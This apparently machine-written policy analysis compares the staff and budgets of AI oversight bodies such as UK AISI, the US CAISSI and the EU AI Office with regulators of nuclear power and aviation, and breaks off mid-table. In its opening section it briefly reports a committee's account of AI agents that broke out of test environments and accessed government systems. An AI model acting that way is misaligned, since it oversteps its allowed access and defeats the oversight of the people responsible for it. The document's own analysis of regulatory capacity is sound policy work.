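# Comparing the capacity of AI oversight bodies with regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking

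## What a comparison of regulators measures

Governments set up specialised public bodies to regulate industries that can do large-scale harm. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees power reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft and airlines, and other agencies oversee medicines and banks. These regulators employ thousands of people. The bodies that oversee advanced artificial intelligence are far smaller and younger. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, was set up in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. Writers on AI policy often compare the headcounts or budgets of the two groups. What these comparisons show depends on what each agency does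 and how much it has to oversee, and people often conclude more from them than they can support.

The AI bodies deal mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments fear that such models could help people mount cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, or could manipulate human behaviour. The UK institute works on these risks, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The models' own conduct has also become a worry. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

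### What a hazard regulator does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for nuclear power, lists the jobs of a nuclear regulator in its *Regulatory framework*, and most of them would fit other hazardous industries. The regulator writes the rules and decides who may operate under them. Nobody may start an activity without permission unless the rules exempt it or only require the operator to notify the regulator. The burden of proof is on the applicant, who must submit "an adequate demonstration of safety". The regulator reviews that evidence before it grants the licence and again over the life of the facility. It inspects on a schedule and in response to events, sometimes without warning. It enforces the rules when it finds a breach, and it must make the operator correct any risk that was unforeseen at licensing. It also has to keep the public informed.

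Some regulators test the product themselves. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls. Its researchers analyse the results, publish them and prescribe national standards. The Associated Press used this example to show how differently governments treat AI, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Industries also differ in who investigates accidents. NRC investigators interview key staff and read a plant's operating logs, and the NRC can then change its own rules. In aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates with full access to flight logs and maintenance records, but it has no regulatory powers, so the FAA writes any new rule. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes both arrangements as possible models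 for AI. The difference also affects staff comparisons, because a headcount of the NRC includes its accident investigators while a headcount of the FAA leaves out the Safety Board's.

### Which of these jobs AI bodies do

A dedicated AI body is a public organisation whose main task is to test, study or supervise advanced AI. It need not have the power to compel companies to do anything, and most of the well-known bodies do not.

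The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation, tests leading systems before their public release and informs policymakers about what it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the goodwill of the laboratories, though by their account it has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The Commons committee counts the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system among the gaps in British oversight. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause in October 2026 that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

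The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI; the centre was previously called CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards, reaching voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its duties do not include licensing or enforcement. The wider American arrangements are also voluntary. The White House finalised a framework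 for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The EU AI Office comes closest to an ordinary regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its authority over those rules as exclusive, while national authorities check AI systems already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according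 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

The tasks listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office* include no equivalent of the nuclear licence, which an operator must hold before it starts. The office also does a good deal of work other than supervision. It has units for robotics, innovation policy and AI in health, and it promotes the adoption of AI. Its total headcount therefore overstates the number of people who supervise models.

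UK AISI is a testing laboratory, whereas the NRC also licenses, inspects and punishes, so the NRC's technical reviewers and researchers would be a closer match for UK AISI than the whole agency. The EU AI Office's enforcement staff can be compared with other regulators' enforcement staff, although the Office's staff have only months of experience.

### Capacity and what to divide it by

Capacity is the staff, money, expertise and access to information with which a public body can do its job. The definition excludes legal powers because two agencies with identical staffs may have entirely different powers, and a single score for capacity and powers would hide which of them an agency lacks. Staff and money are easier to count than expertise and access. Agencies usually give staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. A headcount does not show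 whether the staff could design a good test of a model or whether the company would let them run it.

A comparator is a regulator of another hazardous industry against which one measures an AI body. Choosing one assumes a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to AI oversight that we can learn from them. Researchers already treat nuclear power and aviation as members of this class. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that takes the structure and powers of the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for AI agencies. It also lists reasons for caution, including the "black box" nature of AI models and safety goals that may be ambiguous. An engineer can say fairly exactly what it means for a reactor vessel to hold, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose model. If the differences are large enough, we can learn little about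 AI from even a careful count of NRC staff.

Raw size also tells us little until we know how much each agency has to oversee. The basic formula is therefore a ratio:

capacity ratio = capacity of the agency ÷ quantity of the thing it oversees

The denominator in each body's ratio of capacity to what it oversees might be the number of reactors, firms or applications, the industry's revenue, or the harm the industry could be expected to cause. Dividing the comparator's ratio by the AI body's gives the size of the gap. A result of 10 would mean that the comparator has ten times as much capacity per unit of the denominator.

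The choice of denominator can decide the answer. Take two invented agencies, one for ferries and one for AI.

| | Ferry agency | AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTE) | 300 | 100 |
| Firms overseen | 60 | 5 |
| Yearly revenue of those firms | $6 billion | $50 billion |
| Staff per firm | 5 | 20 |
| Staff per $1 billion of revenue | 50 | 2 |

The AI agency has four times as many staff per firm as the ferry agency, but one twenty-fifth as many per dollar of revenue. Both figures are correct, so an advocate on either side could truthfully quote the one that supports their case.

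The ranking of two agencies reverses whenever the ratio of their staffs falls between the ratios of the two denominators. Here the AI agency has a third of the ferry agency's staff, which falls between a twelfth (the ratio of firms) and about eight (the ratio of revenue). Such reversals are likely to be common in real comparisons, because a few very large companies dominate frontier AI.

Under the IAEA's standards, inspection and review should be "commensurate with the radiation risks", which suggests measuring a regulator's capacity relative to the risk it oversees rather than the number of buildings. Frontier AI has no settled measure of risk, so analysts use things they can count instead.

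A ratio also describes one moment. An agency can double its staff and still fall behind if the denominator grows faster than its capacity. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told The Star that "governments are losing pace every day". In terms of the formula, she is claiming that this is happening, and a single year's figures could neither confirm nor refute it.

### Smaller, too small, and neglected

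People use the same ratio to answer three questions: whether an AI oversight body is smaller than other regulators, whether it is too small, and whether more funding for it would do more good than the same money spent elsewhere. Each question after the first requires additional evidence.

Counting can show whether one AI body is smaller than another. The Associated Press made such a claim when it reported that CAISI's yearly allocation was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Checking this requires both budgets for the same year and a statement of what each includes. The news agency added that Britain is "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies", implying that the country with the bigger AI industry ought to have the bigger budget. That may well be right, but comparing the two budgets does not establish it.

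To show that a body is too small, one has to know what its work requires. A body with a tenth of the NRC's staff could be large enough if it had a twentieth of the work. A body with as many staff as the NRC could still be too small if the NRC itself were understaffed. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement demands ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An estimate based on the work is the right kind of evidence that a body is too small, though its accuracy depends on the forecast of that work.

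Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to what could usefully be spent on it. Funders care about it because early resources tend to achieve more than later ones. An oversight body can be too small and still be a poor use of extra money. UK AISI could hire more testers, for instance, but they could not test a model that a company declined to share, and in that case a change in the law might be worth more than extra staff. A testing institute might also have all the staff its present duties require while the problem stays neglected, because no agency has the duty to investigate accidents or halt a dangerous system. Staffing ratios therefore cannot establish that AI oversight deserves more money. That would require estimating what the money would change there and elsewhere, and counting what companies, charities and universities already spend on the same problem.

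The order of work follows from these distinctions. The first step is to count the staff of dedicated AI bodies, then the AI staff in other agencies. The second is to count the regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking, each with its own unit of work, such as a reactor or a bank. The third is to add the expertise that regulators draw from outside, since an agency that can call on a national laboratory has more capacity than its own staff provide. These figures are needed before choosing a common denominator, and then allowing for differences in legal powers and asking whether mature regulators are a fair comparison at all. An estimate of AI staffing based on the tasks themselves provides a check that does not depend on the comparators. The question of neglect comes last because it requires all of these results and an estimate of what further spending would achieve.

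## Counting the staff and budgets of dedicated AI bodies

The AI side of the comparison consists mostly of three bodies, CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office, which report their size differently. UK AISI gives its yearly funding and a rounded number of technical staff on its website. The most detailed budget figures for CAISI come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to give the centre more money. The EU AI Office's headcount varies depending on which units are included.

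The table is current as of early December 2026. A cell marked "unknown" does not mean that the figure is zero or that no official figure exists.

| Body | Yearly budget | Total staff | Technical staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | About $15 million, a third of it from a loan | Unknown | Unknown | Fiscal 2026, IFP |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $89 million) | Unknown, but higher than the technical count | More than 100 | Undated web page, AI Security Institute |
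| EU AI Office | Unknown | More than 140 | Unknown; over 40 people work in the safety unit | June 2026 |
| Institutes in Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The dollar figure for Britain uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. That rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

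For almost every number in the table, another published figure is much larger or smaller. Usually both are accurate but measure different things.

### The American budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. IFP's figure of $15 million is the full appropriation plus half the loan.

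The Associated Press report on ABC News put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation without the loan. Either figure is usable if the writer says which one it is. The $15 million, which includes the loan, is closer to what the centre could spend in 2026, while the $10 million is closer to what Congress has agreed to. Including the loan is debatable because the fund approved it before the centre took on its present duties and for a narrower purpose, mainly helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. IFP counts it because the work overlaps. The appropriation is for "up to" $10 million, so that figure is a ceiling.

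For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion to pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. This is part of a $173 million NIST request for measurement and standards in critical and emerging technologies, which could be mistaken for the smaller figure.

After a budget request in the United States, House and Senate committees write their own spending bills, and an agency can spend only what an enacted law appropriates. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for everything the bill covers, which includes the Commerce and Justice departments and NASA. It mentions artificial intelligence among the fields the committee wants to support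 at NIST and two other science agencies. Any amount for CAISSI in such a statement is also a recommendation, which the centre cannot use to hire staff.

In early December, Congress was funding the government through a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies near their previous level of funding. The resolution expires on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as unsettled.

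In June, the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits Congress to fund a programme up to some level, but Congress must pass a separate appropriation to supply the money.

The size of the proposed increase depends on these distinctions. The $27 million the administration wants for the centre is 170 percent more than $10 million, but 80 percent more than $15 million. If Congress gave the centre only the $11 million base and the loan ran out, its resources would fall from $15 million to $11 million, or by about a quarter.

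### Estimating the American headcount

NIST gives no staff number on its official page for the centre. The budget allows a rough estimate. IFP reckons that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover NIST's other internal costs. In its model of a better-funded centre, it adds 10 percent to personnel costs for overhead. It then sets aside 10 percent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Total spending is therefore 1.10 × 1.18, or about 1.3, times the cost of personnel, which gives:

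staff ≈ budget ÷ (1.3 × $350,000)

A budget of $15 million would pay for about 33 people and one of $10 million for about 22. These are estimates of what the money could buy, so they should not go in the headcount column. IFP chose these proportions for its ideal centre, and the real one may spend more on computing or employ more junior people. The same formula gives about 195 people for UK AISI's £66 million. That is consistent with the institute's published staff figures, but those are too imprecise to test the formula well.

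A small centre can also have more people working for it than its own budget pays for. The stopgaps IFP suggests for CAISSI include temporary assignments from outside the federal government and staff lent free of charge by partner agencies, which keep them on their own payrolls. A good headcount would make clear whether it includes such people, and a count across the whole government would have to include them only once.

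### Who runs the American centre

CAISI formally belongs to NIST, but its lines of authority became less clear during 2026. In about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this account from the news website The Information. A White House official told the website that there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

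The Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity, added in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Because the accounts rest on unnamed officials and describe a plan and an informal arrangement, it is still safest to list the centre under NIST, with a note about the White House.

Even three people could affect a count this small. If they moved to the White House payroll, the centre might lose a tenth of its staff. If they kept their Commerce Department posts while working in the White House, two offices could count them as staff.

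The centre's leadership has also been unstable. It gained and lost a director within days in April. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head. Raman was still running the rest of NIST, so he adds one to CAISI's headcount but much less than one FTE. The Associated Press also mentions other departures from the centre but doesn't give a number.

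By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. NIST's page for the centre includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The halt removes a useful check on capacity, because published evaluations show outsiders roughly how much work an agency does, even if they do not know how many people did it.

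Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. A capacity count would include any extra funding but would not measure a loss of independence.

### The British budget

UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The Star, reprinting a *New York Times* article from May 2026, described the institute as "backed by £360mil of government money" and compared this with the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive in one year. The article correctly concluded that the British institute was larger and better funded. But the £360 million is presumably a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year,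 so dividing one figure by the other would greatly overstate the difference in annual funding.

| British figure | American figure | British ÷ American |
|---|---|---|
| £360 million in total ($480 million) | $10 million appropriated for one year | 48 |
| £66 million a year ($89 million) | $10 million appropriated for one year | 9 |
| £66 million a year ($89 million) | $15 million including the loan | 6 |
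| £66 million a year ($89 million) | $27 million requested for 2027 | 3 |

The ratios of nine and six are the appropriate ones because they compare annual sums of money. The Associated Press's "about one-eighth" falls between them. The years don't align exactly, because Britain's financial year begins in April and the American one in October.

A new British figure could be misread in the same way. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announces an "additional £120 million investment" in the institute, in a line that gives no period. Elsewhere the announcement promises "£10 million per year" for research on AI and jobs, so the £120 million, which has no such label, may not be an annual sum.

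The institute's yearly budget depends heavily on the period the £120 million covers. If the institute received it all in one year on top of its £66 million, its budget would nearly triple to £186 million. Spread evenly, the money would bring the yearly total to £106 million over three years or £90 million over five. Until the government gives the years, the right entry for the budget is £66 million a year, with the £120 million in a separate note.

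The institute's money is also listed with other security spending, such as £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities. These other sums are not part of the institute's budget. The biosecurity initiative includes a new laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits let the laboratory use the companies' models but cannot be used to pay salaries, so adding them to a cash budget would be a mistake.

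Computing and grants raise a similar problem for UK AISI itself. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing facilities, and says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. The computing access is part of its capacity, since a tester can do little without enough computing power. But other researchers share those facilities, and adding the facilities' full value to the institute's budget would make the budget look more than twenty times as large. The grants pay for research by outside teams, and it is not clear whether they come out of the £66 million, so a careful table would list them separately and leave them out of the total.

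Salaries probably account for less of the budget than one might expect. The Star reports that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 technical staff all earned that much, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 22 percent of the £66 million budget. Including other employment costs, using IFP's multiplier of 1.8 from American data, would raise the share to about 40 percent. The rest has to cover the other teams, any further technical staff, computing, contracts and perhaps grants, so a body with twice the budget of another does not necessarily have twice the staff.

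### The British headcount

The Star gives UK AISI "roughly 100 employees". The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff and also lists policy, operations and strategy teams. These figures count different groups, so the first should be compared with a regulator's total staff and the second with its engineers and scientists.

IFP found that organisations like UK AISI have one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support workers, not counting the policy teams. The institute's total is therefore probably well above 110, though the exact figure is unknown.

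The age of the figure is also uncertain. It comes from an undated web page that names Adam Beaumont as interim director and Jade Leung as chief technology officer, posts they both held in May 2026. Leung took a new role in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors on 30 November. The page's text therefore probably dates from before the autumn, and the staff and budget figures may be just as old.

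Leung's new post shows why headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTEs) can differ. She is both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a new group at the centre of government, so adding the two organisations' headcounts would count her twice.

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government broke up that department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under the old department.

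Reorganisations like this can produce false trends. Departmental accounts for the two years could show spending on AI security disappearing from one department and growing in another, even though the institute had neither gained nor lost anything. The Cabinet Office's total for AI will also include people who help civil servants use chatbots and other tools rather than oversee frontier models.

Name changes cause similar problems. An archive search for "CAISSI" will miss everything the centre did as CAISI or as the US AI Safety Institute, and a list drawn from sources of different dates could include the same body two or three times.

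### The European headcount

Staff figures for the EU AI Office range from about 40 to more than 140, depending on what is counted. The Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Another count gives 71 people in the two units connected with enforcement. Plans for 2027 include about 40 posts.

The figures differ mainly because they count different parts of the office. The figure of 140 covers the whole office, including units that do not supervise models. The figure of 71, about half the total, covers the two units that deal with enforcement. The safety unit, with 40 people, is probably one of these, which would leave about 30 in the other. The figure of 40 is the closest to a count of people who evaluate models, though it will also include managers and others who do no testing.

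Of the three current figures, 71 is the best count of the staff who apply the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The figure for the safety unit is a better starting point for comparing Europe's technical testers with Britain's.

The choice of which staff to count reverses the ranking of the two bodies. Comparing the European office's 140 staff with the 100 British employees reported by The Star would make the European body appear 40 percent larger. Counting only the people closest to model testing gives just over 40 in Brussels and more than 100 in London. The second comparison is better but still rough, because some of the British technical staff do long-term research that an enforcement office might never undertake.

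The 40 posts for 2027 are permissions to employ people, and some may be filled late or not at all. Adding 40 to 71 gives 111, but the enforcement units would reach that number only if every post were new, all of them went to those two units, the office filled them all and nobody left in the meantime. If existing staff moved into some of the posts, the total would rise by less. The 40 posts belong in a separate column, next to the date by which the office expects to fill them.

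The office's budget is harder to isolate than its staff, because money the European Commission spends on AI may go to research programmes or to helping firms adopt the technology. Dividing that spending by the office's 140 officials would greatly overstate its budget per official. Staff numbers are therefore the safer measure for comparisons that include the EU.

### The smaller institutes

The Star lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed institutes similar to Britain's. South Korea has one too. Leaving these bodies out would make any estimate of the world's total capacity to test frontier AI too low.

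The institutes should go into the table only if the figures come from them or their governments, because the problems above are likely to be worse for small bodies. A launch announcement may give several years' funding as one sum. An institute inside a university or larger agency may borrow much of its staff, and its host's headcount would be a very poor substitute for its own. Until someone has checked those points for each country, a world total can only be a lower bound.

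### Pay and recruitment

The British and American centres face nearly the same limit on ordinary pay. The Star converts UK AISI's £145,000 maximum to about $195,000. The top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the general US civil service scale, paid $195,200 in 2025. IFP argues that CAISSI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this to compete with industry, which it could do under special rules for senior scientific posts.

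AI companies can pay many times as much. The Star reports that many of the British institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there, and that some describe the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If many do, the institute will have to keep hiring to stay the same size, and a headcount on a single day will not show how much experience it is losing.

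Conflict-of-interest rules can add to the cost of joining. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion was in prospect. Hogarth called the choice "expensive". Few recruits will give up as much, but a researcher with shares in a previous employer may face a similar decision.

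For these reasons, staff numbers do not rise in proportion to budgets. The £120 million for UK AISI could pay for many testers at the salary limit of £145,000, but the funding alone will not raise that limit, and the people the institute most wants to hire have the best offers elsewhere.

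## Counting AI oversight spread across other agencies

Many of the public employees who oversee AI are outside CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office, so counting only those three bodies understates governments' capacity. Counting every agency that deals with AI would overstate it, probably by much more. NIST, the parent of CAISSI, illustrates both errors. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISSI. These figures come from a letter by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies, which asked House appropriators for more funding. Adding the three figures would count CAISSI's $10 million three times. Counting only CAISSI leaves out the other $45 million for AI, while counting all of NIST includes unrelated work such as atomic clocks and fire research.

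### A rule for who counts

One way out is to sort people by what they do, whichever agency employs them. Three rings are enough for most purposes.

| Ring | Who belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Staff who assess frontier models | A CAISSI evaluator |
| Middle | Staff who assess AI in particular uses | A reviewer of software that reads X-rays |
| Outer | Staff who defend against AI-enabled threats | An analyst who finds software flaws before attackers with AI do |

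A narrow count includes only the inner ring, a middle count adds the staff who assess particular uses of AI, and a broad count includes everyone in the table. All three exclude the many government staff whose AI work is not oversight, such as civil servants who buy chatbots for a tax office or give grants to AI start-ups.

Standards work can be hard to classify. A NIST scientist who designs a test of whether frontier models can break into computers belongs in the inner ring. A colleague who maintains NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, fits better in the middle ring. Most of NIST's other $45 million probably belongs there too, although some may pay for basic measurement research that has little to do with oversight.

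Many officials spend only part of their time on AI, so the count also needs fractional attribution, which means counting the share of each person's time that goes to the work in question:

staff in a ring = sum over all groups of (people × share of their time spent on that ring's work)

If a regulator has 60 medical device reviewers who each spend a fifth of the year on devices that contain AI, together they add 12 FTE to the middle ring. Each person counts for at most one FTE, however many AI projects list them as a member. Reporting the 60 alongside the 12 is useful because 60 people who see an AI product now and then are unlikely to know as much about it as 12 full-time specialists.

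### Regulators that meet AI in their own industries

Most middle-ring staff work for regulators that existed long before frontier AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, bank supervisors examine the models lenders use, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees automated driving. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about AI products. In Europe, data protection authorities investigate how AI companies use personal data.

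These bodies could change a middle count a great deal, and their AI staff are the hardest to count. Most of their employees never handle an AI product, so their total headcounts are not useful here. A better estimate would use the number of AI cases each body handled in a year and the hours a typical case took. If those figures are unavailable, an analyst can estimate a low and a high share of staff time spent on AI and calculate a total for each.

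The EU AI Act requires each member state to name national authorities to supervise AI systems on its market. According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its consultation on the law that year found that delays in naming these authorities were among the problems that could disrupt the rules. An authority that has been named but has no AI staff yet should count as zero.

The same proposal would move some of this work to Brussels. The EU AI Office would oversee many AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. It would also run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The Commission estimated that the office would need 53 full-time equivalent staff for this and expected to redeploy existing employees to fill 15 of those positions.

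Only 38 of the proposal's 53 posts would be new to the Commission, and national authorities would need fewer people because they would no longer supervise those systems, so Europe would gain fewer than 53 overseers. The 38 posts may be the same as the roughly 40 in the EU AI Office's plans for 2027, since the figures are so close. Adding them without checking could count the same posts twice. If the office does take on this work, it will have staff in both the inner and middle rings, which is another reason to sort people rather than whole agencies.

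California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury 2026). California's law directs reports of serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's provides for an office within its Department of Financial Services. State employees who analyse what frontier developers send them belong in the inner ring, even if there are only a handful. Their jobs may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

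### The order of 2 June 2026

An executive order that President Trump signed in June is the biggest complication for a narrow count of the United States, because it gave the leading roles in testing frontier models to agencies other than CAISSI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three agencies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not name CAISSI.

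| Agency | Role under the order | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Shares the lead on a classified test of models' cyber abilities; its director has the final say on "covered frontier models" | Inner |
| Treasury | Shares the lead on testing and access to models; leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Inner and outer |
| CISA | Shares the lead on testing and access to models; issues directives on the cyber defence of civilian agencies | Inner and outer |
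| NIST | Advises on testing and access to models | Inner |
| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Outer |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | None; the recruits count where they work |

Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order defines the NSA director's role loosely, and people have interpreted it differently. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) read it as letting the director decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it. On either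 reading, the NSA needs people who understand frontier models, and they belong in the inner ring.

The Energy Department got its role three days later, in a separate presidential memorandum on national security. It is to work with the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this work could include joint testing and research. Staff who guard data centres belong in the outer ring, but they would move to the inner ring if they tested the models themselves.

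By August the NSA already had a key role in the voluntary testing programme and wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The agency does not publish its headcount. If CAISSI's $10 million appropriation pays for about 22 people, as estimated earlier, a team of 20 at the NSA would nearly double the American narrow count but would not appear in any public figure. The published American number is therefore a lower bound, and the true number may be much higher.

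CISA is hard to count for a different reason. The agency received full access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in June, but the White House had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Staff who use the model to find holes in federal networks are defenders and go in the outer ring, but they are assessing the model if they study what it can do. Until it is clear which they do, a fair count would show them separately.

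Little of this new work will show up in budgets either, because the order relies on money that agencies already have. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. Existing staff will presumably do at least some of the work. If a Treasury analyst moves to the clearinghouse for half the week, the outer ring gains 0.5 FTE, but the analyst's previous work at the Treasury loses the same amount of time.

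### A total for Britain

Britain is easier to count because the government has published more of the sums. The October 2026 announcement from HM Treasury contained four security lines, which add up to £415 million:

- £120 million more for UK AISI, which goes in the inner ring.
- £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medicines against them.
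- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences. This includes a £25 million challenge fund for British companies.
- £70 million for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will initially work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). This work does not involve testing frontier models, so the lab belongs in the outer ring. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare to regulate drugs designed with AI, which is middle-ring work but probably a small part of what the lab does. Because the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, a civil service headcount may miss its staff. The cyber shield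 and the vulnerability centre also belong in the outer ring.

Calculating a yearly total requires several assumptions. The announcement gives no period for the security money. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists one smaller item, for an AI Economics Institute, that runs for three years, so the table spreads all the October money over three years too, which is a guess. For the outer ring, the table counts roughly the share of the work that would be unnecessary if AI posed no threat. Pathogen surveillance would be needed anyway, so the table counts only 20 percent of it. It counts half of the other defensive lines, for lack of a better estimate.

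For the middle ring, the table uses a placeholder of 100 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI across Britain's sector regulators and data protection authority combined, at an assumed full cost of £100,000 each.

| Budget line | Ring | £ million a year | Share counted | £ million counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, existing budget | Inner | 66 | 100% | 66 |
| UK AISI, October money | Inner | 40 | 100% | 40 |
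| Sector and data regulators (assumed) | Middle | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Outer | 33 | 50% | 17 |
| Pathogen tracking and medicines | Outer | 22 | 20% | 4 |
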